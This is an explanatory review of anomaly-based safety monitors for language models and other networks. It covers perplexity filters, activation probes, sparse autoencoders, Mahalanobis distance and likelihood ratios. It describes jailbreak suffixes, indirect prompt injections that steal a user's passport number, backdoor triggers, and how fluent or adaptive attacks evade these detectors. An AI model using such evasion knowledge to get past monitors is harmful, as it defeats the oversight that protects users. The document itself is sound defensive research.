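# Unexplained residuals as safety signals in neural networks

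## What a residual is and why it is used as an alarm

An unexplained residual is the part of a new case that a simple model of normal cases does not explain. In neural network safety, the case may be a prompt, the numbers a network computes while processing it, or an output together with the computation that led to it. Several monitoring methods measure the residual and raise an alarm when it is large. They rely on an attack or malfunction being measurably different from ordinary use, even if nobody has seen it before.

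Jailbreaks offer a simple example. A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a language model produce what its developers trained it to refuse, and in 2023 Zou and colleagues published a program that writes such prompts automatically. It takes a forbidden request, appends 20 tokens (the words and word fragments in which a language model handles text) and swaps them over 500 rounds of search to find a suffix that makes the model comply. The suffix is usually gibberish. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested whether the gibberish alone was enough to detect the attack. A language model assigns a probability to every token given the tokens before it, so they averaged how improbable a prompt's tokens were (perplexity is a version of this average) and blocked any prompt above a threshold. They set the threshold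 at the score of the most improbable request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English with no suffix attached. On five chat models, no more than 1% of the suffixed prompts got through, even though the filter was built without any suffixed prompts.

### The four steps

Nearly every alarm of this kind follows the same template.

1. Choose reference data, the examples that count as normal.
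2. Fit an explaining model to them, which predicts, summarises or rebuilds normal cases.
3. Compute an anomaly score for each new case, a number that grows as the case fits the explaining model less well.
4. Set a threshold on the score, above which the alarm sounds.

In the filter that Jain and colleagues built, the chat model also served as the explaining model, its training text was the reference data, and AdvBench was used only at the fourth step. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, applied the template to language models' internal representations. They collected about 206,000 safe examples per model, sorted the model's representations of them into clusters, and scored a new case by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster. The detector labelled the case unsafe if its score s(x) exceeded a threshold τ. The template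 is also used in computer security, where the detector in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) takes only benign system logs as reference data and scores new log entries by perplexity.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies in terms of probability. Let p⁺(x) be the probability density of normal cases. Anomalies are all x with p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where τ is set so low that normal cases seldom have a density at or below it. This requires normal cases to be concentrated in a limited region, while anomalies may lie anywhere outside it. For most real data p⁺ is unknown, so each method substitutes a score that can be computed.

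### Activations, probes and autoencoders

Many methods score activations instead of prompts. Activations are the vectors of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and token. Current language models are transformers, stacks of layers connected by what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. For each token, the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer reads from this sum and adds its output to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token.

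A residual is what remains after an explaining model has accounted for as much as it can. It is different from the residual stream, which carries everything the layers have passed forward about a token, ordinary or strange. The stream's name comes from an older network design in which each layer adds a correction to its input. The two terms often occur together because many detectors fit their explaining model to the residual stream and measure what the model leaves out.

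A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled property, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google runs on its Gemini models. Each probe converts a prompt's activations into a score between 0 and 1, and a score above a threshold can trigger a safeguard. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the network has already computed the activations.

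A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few features in a large dictionary. For activations of 4,096 numbers, Chen and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000 features, of which roughly 100 were active at a time. Many features match a recognisable concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" as early finds. The SAE error is the activation minus the SAE's reconstruction of it. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, explain that it might work as an alarm because, if the SAE approximates the network's usual activations well, an unfamiliar input should leave a large error, need unusually many features, or both.

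### Hits, false alarms and AUROC

Suppose a detector scores ten prompts, five ordinary and five carrying an attack. The ordinary prompts score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 (the last might contain a pasted list of serial numbers). The attacks score 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The alarm threshold determines both the false positive rate, which is the share of normal cases that raise the alarm, and the true positive rate, which is the share of anomalous cases that do.

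| Alarm sounds above | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| 6.5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 8.5 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds as one number, the chance that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the five attacks with each of the five ordinary prompts gives 25 pairs. The attacks that score 9 and 10 each outscore all five ordinary prompts, and the attacks that score 5, 6 and 7 each outscore four. The attack therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.88.

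Despite that respectable figure, an operator who tolerates no false alarms would catch only two attacks in five. Similarly, at full scale, one of Chen and colleagues' detectors reached an AUROC of 0.937 on Llama 3 8B but caught only 46% of the unsafe cases at a false positive rate of 5%. Because operators can only tolerate low false positive rates, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) computes AUROC only over rates up to 10% and rescales it so that 0.5 still means chance. None of these measures reflects how rare attacks are in real traffic, which also determines what share of the alarms is genuine.

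### From unexplained to unsafe

Someone who treats a high score as a sign of danger infers that the case is novel, that the network therefore behaves differently, and that the different behaviour does harm. Any of these inferences can be wrong.

Ordinary inputs sometimes score high. When Jain and colleagues ran their filter on everyday instructions from a standard test set, it blocked 6% of them on average. A version that scored the prompt ten tokens at a time blocked 9% on average and 16% on one of the five models. They considered such losses untenable for a filter that discards what it flags. A high score can also result from a flaw in the explaining model. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) hypothesizes that a significant part of SAE error comes from regular structure that the SAE never learned. If so, a large error may reflect a gap in the dictionary rather than anything unusual in the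 input.

A network may still give the right answer on a truly novel input. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the test photographs for an image classifier. At a brightness factor of 2, its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A perfect detector of altered photographs would have rejected all of them, including the 80% that the network still classified correctly.

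Different behaviour need not be harmful. When Suresh and colleagues put typing errors into 5% of the words of exam questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 67% to 51%. As they added more errors, more SAE features became active. A monitor of reliability should respond to this change, but for a monitor of misuse it would be a false alarm. Real attacks can be harmless too. The gibberish suffixes succeeded on ChatGLM-6B only 4% of the time and on MPT-7B-Chat 12% of the time, while the perplexity filter blocked at least 99% of them on both models. Most of the attempts it blocked would therefore have failed anyway, although an operator may still want to know who is making them.

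Harmless input that differs from the reference data is usually called benign novelty, and it can cause a detector to raise many false alarms. When Chen and colleagues added to their test two kinds of harmless text that their reference data lacked, the AUROC of their simpler detector on six models fell from between 0.76 and 0.94 to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the models it was below 0.5, meaning that safe cases tended to score higher than unsafe ones. Ruff and colleagues explain the underlying difficulty using a model of ordinary cats. The model assigns a low probability to a dog, a rare breed and a newly created breed, and essentially the same methods detect all three. An operator cannot tell from a low probability alone which of the three the input is.

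The inference also fails in the opposite direction, when a harmful case fits the explaining model well. Jain and colleagues' filter passed every plain-English request in AdvBench because they had set the threshold at the highest score among those requests. The filter detects strange text, so it can miss a dangerous request that is bluntly worded. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same pattern for attacks that plant instructions in material the model retrieves, such as an email. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produces readable sentences.

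Better novelty detection would not remove this problem. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, across 27 datasets and two network designs. In most tests it still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on images similar to those in its training data.

### The rival: a classifier trained on attacks

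An alternative is to train a classifier on labelled examples of attacks, which works very well when labels are plentiful. Alfano and colleagues trained a probe to recognise cyber misuse, using more than a million stretches of conversation labelled harmful or harmless. With thresholds chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, it detected 93.1% of the harmful stretches in new conversations.

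Residuals are used as alarms partly because, as Ruff and colleagues point out, labelled anomalies often do not exist, and those that do seldom cover every form an anomaly can take. Sometimes the defender cannot obtain them even in principle. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with models from a third party who may have planted a hidden trigger, and whoever downloads such a model has no examples of the trigger to train on. A detector fitted without attack examples left 9.4% of attacks successful on Llama 3 8B. The best classifier trained on triggered examples left 5.6%, but a defender without such examples could not have built it.

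Classifiers also lose accuracy when the attacks change. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones. Alfano and colleagues trained a probe on long working sessions, and it caught 79% of harmful requests when tested on single questions.

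Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches directly and estimated that, on the five larger models they tested, doing without unsafe examples lowers AUROC by roughly 0.04 to 0.08. The gap is much larger at a usable threshold. With a false positive rate of 5%, the best detector without labels caught between 46% and 73% of unsafe cases, depending on the model, while the supervised probe caught between 91% and 96%. That comparison favours the probe, which had learned from labelled examples of unsafe content. Fomin's held-out figure of 0.912 is a better guide to how a classifier performs against unfamiliar attacks, and it falls within the 0.90 to 0.94 that the best label-free detectors reached on those five models. The test sets differ too much to rank the two approaches, but a good part of a classifier's lead seems to come from having trained on similar attacks.

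## Scoring a prompt by its perplexity

A perplexity filter uses a language model as its explaining model and looks for text that the model predicts badly. A token's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it after reading the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of about 3, and a token with a probability of 1 in 8,100 has a loss of about 9. The perplexity of a prompt x with t tokens is the exponential of its average loss:

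PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 148 means that the tokens were on average as hard to predict as draws from 148 equally likely candidates.

The whole-prompt filter computes this number once and flags the prompt if it exceeds a threshold. The windowed filter computes it for short runs of consecutive tokens and compares the highest value with the threshold. Suppose a prompt has 20 ordinary tokens with an average loss of 3, followed by 10 nonsense tokens with an average loss of 9. The total loss is 20 × 3 + 10 × 9 = 150, or an average of 5 per token.

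| Text scored | Average loss | Perplexity | Above a threshold of 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt (30 tokens) | 5 | 148 | No |
| Window over tokens 1–10 | 3 | 20 | No |
| Window over tokens 11–20 | 3 | 20 | No |
| Window over tokens 21–30 | 9 | 8,103 | Yes |

Only the windowed filter catches this prompt, because the 20 ordinary tokens dilute the suffix in the whole-prompt average. A window that is too long has the same problem. A 20-token window over the end of the prompt would mix ten ordinary tokens with the ten nonsense ones, for an average loss of 6 and a perplexity of about 400, so the filter would miss the suffix. A one-token window would catch it, but would also flag any single word with a loss above 6.9. If the filter cuts the prompt into separate blocks, a block boundary can split the suffix. A window that slides forward one token at a time avoids this, because at some point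 it will line up with the suffix.

An operator who changes the scoring model has to set the threshold again, because perplexity values are not comparable across language models. Models differ in their training text and in how they divide words into tokens. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) criticises perplexity filters for this lack of comparability.

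### The first tests, in 2023

Jain and colleagues tested both the whole-prompt filter and the windowed filter on prompts with the 20-token suffixes that Zou and colleagues' program generates. For the windowed filter, they used blocks of ten tokens and set the threshold at the highest score of any block in AdvBench. The windowed filter stopped every suffixed prompt, including the few that had passed the whole-prompt filter. The share of harmless instructions from the AlpacaEval test set that each filter flagged varied widely with the scoring model.

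| Scoring model | Harmless instructions flagged, whole prompt | Harmless instructions flagged, windowed |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Every row used the same instructions, but the model and the threshold changed. The threshold always came from the most improbable prompt or block in AdvBench, so one odd example could move it a long way. Windowing raised the false positive rate on three models and slightly lowered it on the other two.

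Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and searches for suffixes that are both effective and probable. These suffixes nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter. About 20% passed the windowed filter, but by then the search had given up so much effectiveness that the suffixes worked about as well as no attack. They attributed this to the weakness of the search programs available in 2023 and left open whether better ones would appear. They thought the filter could be useful as a first stage, where prompts with high scores are sent to other defences or used to help identify malicious users.

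Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tried to reduce the false alarms. They used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to score 1,407 prompts from the same attack program and about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven collections. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, but many of these were very short, while an attack contains a full request plus a long suffix. They therefore trained a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens.

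To compare the classifier with plain thresholds they used the F2 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are genuine) with recall R (another name for the true positive rate) and gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The best plain threshold, close to 1,000, reached 87.2%, while the classifier reached 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-written attacks in the test set. Based on the published scores, it appears to have wrongly flagged only one or two of the roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts.

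That is a large improvement over the false positive rates in the table above, but the classifier learned from labelled attacks by a single program. It is therefore no longer a pure residual method, and its rule about length reflects that program's output. The harmless prompts were also an artificial mix. Two thirds came from one collection of training instructions, and Alon and Kamfonas wanted data closer to real conversations.

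NVIDIA includes a perplexity filter in NeMo Guardrails, its toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* names gpt2-large, a bigger version of GPT-2, as the scoring model. The filter checks the beginning and end of prompts longer than 20 words for improbable text, with a default perplexity threshold of 1,845.65. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* reports that the filter detected 49 of 50 optimised attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.04%. However, NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so the 49 detections follow from that choice and are weak evidence about new attacks.

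### Injected text on Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind tested the filter on planted instructions and applied it only to the retrieved text, such as an email, because that is the part an attacker controls. This also keeps the user's words and the earlier conversation from diluting the score.

Three automated methods wrote the planted instructions, which told the model to send the user's passport number to the attacker. Beam Search adds unreadable strings of tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP write ordinary sentences. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1% on harmless emails, the filter detected 75% of the Beam Search texts on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. It detected none of the Actor Critic or TAP texts on either model. In a further experiment on window length, 20 tokens worked best, with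 81% detection and no false alarms. Jain and colleagues had found that 10 tokens worked best on average for their suffixes, so the best length seems to depend on the attack and the surrounding text.

A detection rate of 75% is less useful than it sounds because an attacker can write several texts and send the best one. The team tested this on Gemini 2.0, again with a false positive rate of 1%, in a scenario where the attacker plants the instructions in a calendar invitation. For each method, they took the most successful text and counted how often it both passed the filter and obtained the passport number.

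| Method | Success of the best text, no defence | Success of the best text, perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| TAP (readable) | 100% | 99.8% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 96.8% | 65.4% |
| Beam Search (unreadable) | 98.6% | 97.8% |

The filter made almost no difference even for Beam Search. The figures come from different Gemini versions and scenarios, so they do not directly contradict each other. They also measure different things, since a filter can detect a high share of attack texts and still miss the most effective one. When an attacker can reuse a planted instruction against many people, the success of the best text is the more relevant measure.

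### Harmless text with a high perplexity

Google DeepMind's team also warned that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and might cause many false alarms. They doubted that one threshold and one window length would suit every topic. Alon and Kamfonas found higher perplexity scores in single words and short phrases, particularly those with non-English words, mathematical expressions, program code, misspellings or irregular symbols. NVIDIA intends its filter for English only and expects significantly more false positives on other languages and code.

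Short prompts score high partly because the first tokens of any text are the hardest to predict, and a short prompt has few later tokens to bring the average down. Four tokens with a loss of 8 each give a perplexity of almost 3,000. Some one-word messages in Alon and Kamfonas's data, such as "continue" and "thanks", had no perplexity, presumably because a single token has nothing before it to predict it from. A chatbot filter therefore needs a rule for prompts it cannot score. Since these messages make sense as replies in a conversation, the filter would also do better to score a reply together with the messages before it.

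Other languages, dialect spellings and typing errors can also raise the score, because a scoring model trained mainly on standard English often breaks an unfamiliar word into several improbable fragments. Whether this triggers the alarm depends on how many fragments fall close together. In a ten-token window with an average loss of 3, replacing one token with a fragment that has a loss of 12 raises the perplexity from 20 to 49, far below a threshold of 1,000. Five such fragments raise it to about 1,800. So an isolated typing error should not trigger the alarm under a ten-token window, but a sentence full of errors, or one in a language the model hardly knows, could.

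None of these evaluations measured how often that happens or gave a false positive rate for a particular language, a dialect or misspelled text. The closest evidence comes from *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026), which took half of its harmless prompts from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in several languages. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested each model on 1,012 harmless prompts and as many attacks. On Llama 2 7B, with the threshold chosen to balance precision and recall, between 34% and 45% of the prompts that the windowed filters flagged were harmless, depending on the length of the window. However, this was a stress test that deliberately used harmless prompts with perplexities as high as those of fluent attacks, and the results were not separated by language. They advise operators to audit false positive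 rates across languages and subjects.

Replacing the filter with a trained classifier would not necessarily solve the language problem. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) compared a new multilingual jailbreak detector with 14 existing methods. Methods that asked a GPT or Claude model for a verdict performed consistently across languages. Most of the others did well in English but much worse in languages with little training text, probably because their training examples hardly covered those languages. These were general detection failures rather than false alarms by a perplexity filter, but they are a reason to test any replacement on the same languages.

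### Fluent attacks

The filter has a more basic weakness against attacks in ordinary language. Alon and Kamfonas found that 79 jailbreaks written by hand for GPT-4 had perplexities similar to those of regular text. Their classifier missed all 23 of the jailbreaks that were in the test set.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) later examined the same weakness on newer models. The researchers collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub, and added some of their own. The prompts use role play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. The researchers sent them to six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and tested several defences that work on the input. Their perplexity filter used ten-token windows and was tested at ratio thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. It flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records (100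 prompts, six models, five thresholds). The jailbreak succeeded in 346 of them, or 11.5%, compared with 13.3% without any defence.

The result is clear, but there is less evidence than the 3,000 records suggest, because the same 100 prompts recur throughout. The four higher thresholds also add nothing about detection, since a prompt that does not reach a ratio of 2 cannot reach 10. The set contained no gibberish suffixes, so it did not test whether the detector could flag anything in this configuration. The earlier experiment by Alon and Kamfonas fills that gap, since its classifier missed every handwritten jailbreak but caught nearly every machine-written one. Pratap and colleagues report that their jailbreaks had perplexities at or below the range of harmless prompts, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag most ordinary traffic.

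The pattern also appears outside chatbots. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) applied perplexity thresholds to attacks on image generators. A threshold of 1,000 missed more than 80% of the unsafe prompts. At 400, the filter did no better than guessing, because it flagged harmless prompts about as often as unsafe ones, or more often.

Fluent attacks no longer have to be handwritten. Several newer programs search for wording that is both natural and effective, which the 2023 search could not find. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested five attack programs, including Zou and colleagues' original one and several that aim for fluency. Across six chat models, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, because they had deliberately matched the harmless prompts to the fluent attacks on this score. Windowed perplexity still reached between 0.77 and 0.91 with the best window for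 each model, which was one token on two models, ten on three and fifteen on one. Many machine-written attacks thus still contain a few improbable tokens even when their average perplexity is ordinary, although the 200 gibberish suffixes among the 1,012 attacks will have made detection easier.

A detector can use more of this local signal if it accumulates evidence over successive tokens instead of averaging within a fixed window. Alshaalan and Rodrigues subtract a baseline from each token's value, add the differences to a running total and reset the total to zero whenever it would become negative. One rare word raises the total briefly, while a long run of slightly unusual tokens raises it steadily. On Llama 2 7B, accumulating token losses gave an AUROC of 0.918, against 0.783 for the single highest loss. Their main detector, which accumulates the model's uncertainty about the next token,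 reached 0.878. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* also works on individual tokens and takes their neighbours into account.

The advantage was less robust when the researchers set the threshold on some attack programs and tested it on another. Their main detector then did no better than the best windowed filter on precision and recall combined. Both methods still ranked prompts well, with an AUROC near 0.9 for a more sensitive version of the detector, but a threshold tuned to known attacks did not transfer well to a new one.

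The perplexity filter is therefore suited to detecting strings that a program has optimised without regard for readability, in traffic that is mostly prose in a language the scoring model predicts well. These strings have high perplexity because they contain tokens that are improbable in context. A fluent request for something dangerous may contain no such tokens. For example, a role-play scenario about a chemist can be as probable as any other story, whatever the chemist explains. Scores based on the probability of text or activations generally share this difficulty.

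The limitation also affects how an operator can combine the filter with other defences. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested their score as a gate in front of Llama Guard, a separate language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. Only prompts that scored above a threshold went on to Llama Guard. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks, their gate saved 34% to 42% of the calls to Llama Guard, depending on its version, with about the same overall accuracy on attacks. The best gate based on windowed perplexity saved 14% to 18%.

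However, every attack in that stream had an optimised suffix. A gate using any of the thresholds in the 2026 audit would have kept all 100 of the audit's jailbreaks from reaching the classifier, including any the classifier might have recognised. Running the gate and the classifier side by side, so that either can flag a prompt, gives up the savings, but the classifier could still catch a fluent attack.

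## Scoring an activation by distance, density and entropy

The idea behind the perplexity filter also works on activations if the operator first fits a probability model p to the activations of normal prompts. The surprise of a new activation x is −log p(x), the counterpart of a token's loss. Because activations are continuous, p(x) is a density (probability per unit of volume), which can exceed 1 and make the surprise negative. This doesn't affect an alarm, which depends only on the differences between surprises.

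### Mahalanobis distance

A common choice for p is a Gaussian, the bell curve in many dimensions. The operator estimates its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ from the reference data. The covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The surprise is then

−log p(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + constant

The square root of (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) is the Mahalanobis distance. Because the constant is the same for every x, ranking cases by this distance gives the same order as ranking them by surprise.

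If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides each coordinate's deviation by its standard deviation, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1 on normal prompts, so their standard deviations are 10 and 1.

| Move away from the mean | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance | Added surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
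| 10 along the first axis | 10 | √(10²/100) = 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 along the second axis | 5 | √(5²/1) = 5 | 12.5 |

The first move is twice as long as the second, but normal prompts often produce moves like it. The density is still 61% of its peak after the first move, compared with about four millionths after the second. A detector based on this distance can therefore catch an attack that shifts the activation only slightly, as long as the shift is in a direction in which activations from normal prompts hardly vary.

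The distance also depends on correlations between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so they normally rise and fall together. Raising both by 1 from their means gives a distance of about 1. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives a distance of about 4.5, although neither coordinate is unusual by itself.

### Noise in quiet directions

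Dividing by a small variance also magnifies errors in that variance. If the true variance in some direction is 1 but the estimate is 0.04, an ordinary deviation of 1 gets a score of 5 instead of 1. Such errors are common when there are few reference prompts relative to the number of dimensions in an activation. With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the reference data vary in at most 199 directions. The estimated variance in the other 3,897 is zero, so the covariance matrix has no inverse.

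One remedy is to add a small constant to the variance in every direction. In the two-number example, adding 1 to both variances barely changes the first score and lowers the second from 5 to 3.5. Another is to keep only the directions in which normal activations vary most, but this discards the low-variance directions where a subtle attack might appear. Neither remedy deals with benign novelty, such as a language or document format missing from the reference data. Such inputs can also move activations in a low-variance direction, and the distance will magnify that move just as much.

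*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) avoids the magnification by counting neurons with unusual values. For each neuron in a classifier, it records the range of values on normal data, leaving out a small percentage at each end. The anomaly score is the number of neurons outside their range, so one noisy neuron can add only 1. On 12 collections of tabular data, the average AUROC was at least 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best competing detector. The paper tests no language models. The count also ignores correlations, so it would miss the case above where one coordinate rises and the other falls.

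How well Mahalanobis distance detects anomalies depends heavily on how much they differ from the training data. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested a version that fits one Gaussian to each known class and measures the distance to the nearest. With a classifier of clothing pictures, it separated clothing from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.942. Its AUROC was only 0.525 when it had to separate known from unknown bacteria using a classifier of bacterial DNA. Ren, Liu and colleagues suggest that clothes and digits look quite distinct, while the unknown bacteria are close relatives of the known ones.

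Chen and colleagues used a score from the same family, the distance to the nearest cluster, in their comparison on six language models. Other researchers have applied Mahalanobis distance to language models deliberately trained to make errors in certain contexts.

### Why the densest point is not typical

Both the surprise and the Mahalanobis distance treat the mean as the most normal point possible, which makes sense in two dimensions but not in a thousand. In a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, every coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The density is highest at the origin, but almost no samples fall near it. A random sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so it is close to 1,000 and the distance is close to √1,000, or 31.6. Nearly all samples lie at a distance between 29 and 34 from the origin.

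The density at that distance is lower than at the origin by a factor of e⁵⁰⁰, but there is far more volume there. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but it will practically never occur because sequences with about 600 heads are so much more numerous.

An alarm that looks only for low density will therefore never respond to an activation at the origin, even though no normal prompt produces one. A typicality test corrects this by measuring how far the surprise is from its average on normal data, in either direction:

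score(x) = | −log p(x) − H |

Here H is the average surprise, also called the entropy. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the surprise of normal samples varies around H with a standard deviation of about 22. The surprise at the origin is 500 below H, so the test would flag it. But the test reduces each case to one number, so a foreign input with average surprise will pass.

### Foreign images with higher likelihoods

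Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues encountered this problem with image models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a model that can compute the exact density of an image, on one collection of pictures and tested it on another. They measured surprise in bits per dimension, which is the surprise in base-2 logarithms divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a more probable image.

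| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

The model assigned higher likelihood to the foreign images in both cases. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of image model showed the same effect, and averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

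Nalisnick and colleagues explained the gap by the spread of the data. Pictures of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less around them, so they sit closer to the centre of the density. For example, under a Gaussian fitted to data with a variance of 1, those data have an average surprise of 0.5 per dimension above the minimum. Foreign data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25 average only 0.125, which makes them less surprising by 375 in total over 1,000 dimensions. The researchers derived the same relation for a restricted version of Glow, using an approximation they call crude. From it they correctly predicted that turning pictures greyer, which lowers their variance, would raise their likelihood.

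A related explanation is that the likelihood mostly reflects how complex an input is. A plain image is easy to predict even for a model trained on other pictures, because each pixel resembles its neighbours. Under Glow, images of a single constant colour scored 0.589 bits per dimension, more probable than any of the real collections. Hinkamp and colleagues tried to tell astronomy images from ordinary photographs by how badly an autoencoder rebuilt them, and the AUROC was 0.19, far below chance. The same effect may explain this result, since a mostly dark sky may be easy to rebuild.

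### Likelihood ratios

If simplicity raises the likelihood under every model, a second model can help to remove its effect. Ren and colleagues treat an input as a mixture of background, such as the black area around a digit, and meaningful content. They train one model p on the normal data and a background model p₀ on copies of the data with random errors. The errors destroy most of the content but leave the general statistics intact. The score is the log-likelihood ratio:

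LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

A low ratio suggests an anomaly. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution to the ratio cancels out. The following invented figures show how this can reverse a ranking.

| Surprise | Familiar image | Foreign image |
|---|---|---|
| Background, under either model | 100 | 20 |
| Content, under the main model | 200 | 180 |
| Content, under the background model | 300 | 180 |
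| Total under the main model | 300 | 200 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 400 − 300 = 100 | 200 − 200 = 0 |

The foreign image looks more normal than the familiar one when scored by total surprise, because its total is lower. The ratio correctly ranks it as less normal, because the main model predicts its content no better than the background model does.

In the clothing experiment, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels. Switching to the ratio raised the AUROC for detecting digits from 0.091 to 0.996. For house numbers against CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.095 to about 0.93.

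The gain on bacterial DNA was smaller. The models learned from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the test used classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood depended strongly on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies widely among bacteria and is a poor indicator of whether a species is new. The ratio largely removed that dependence and raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. At a true positive rate of 80%, the false positive rate was still 47%.

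Training the background model involves choosing how much to corrupt the training data. Ren and colleagues set this rate using other foreign data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, so their method did use some examples of anomalies. A compression program can also act as the background model. The detector then compares the input's likelihood with how well the program compresses it, which corrects directly for the input's complexity.

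### The limits of a perfect density model

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that these failures would remain even if the operator knew the true density exactly, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data.

Suppose a measurement falls evenly between 0 and 2. Its density is 0.5 everywhere, and no value looks unusual. Now stretch the scale above 1 by a factor of ten, so that the values between 1 and 2 cover the range from 1 to 11. The density there drops to 0.05. Every case is the same as before and no information has disappeared, but half of the cases now have a density ten times lower than the rest. The general rule for an invertible change of coordinates f is

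p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |det J(x)|

where |det J(x)| is the factor by which f expands the volume around x.

Two results follow from this rule. First, for nearly any ranking of cases, there are coordinates in which the true density produces that ranking. Second, for any two points in at least two dimensions, there is a change of coordinates that swaps their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Requiring the data to follow a standard Gaussian therefore would not help. Typicality tests have the same weakness because they also use the density.

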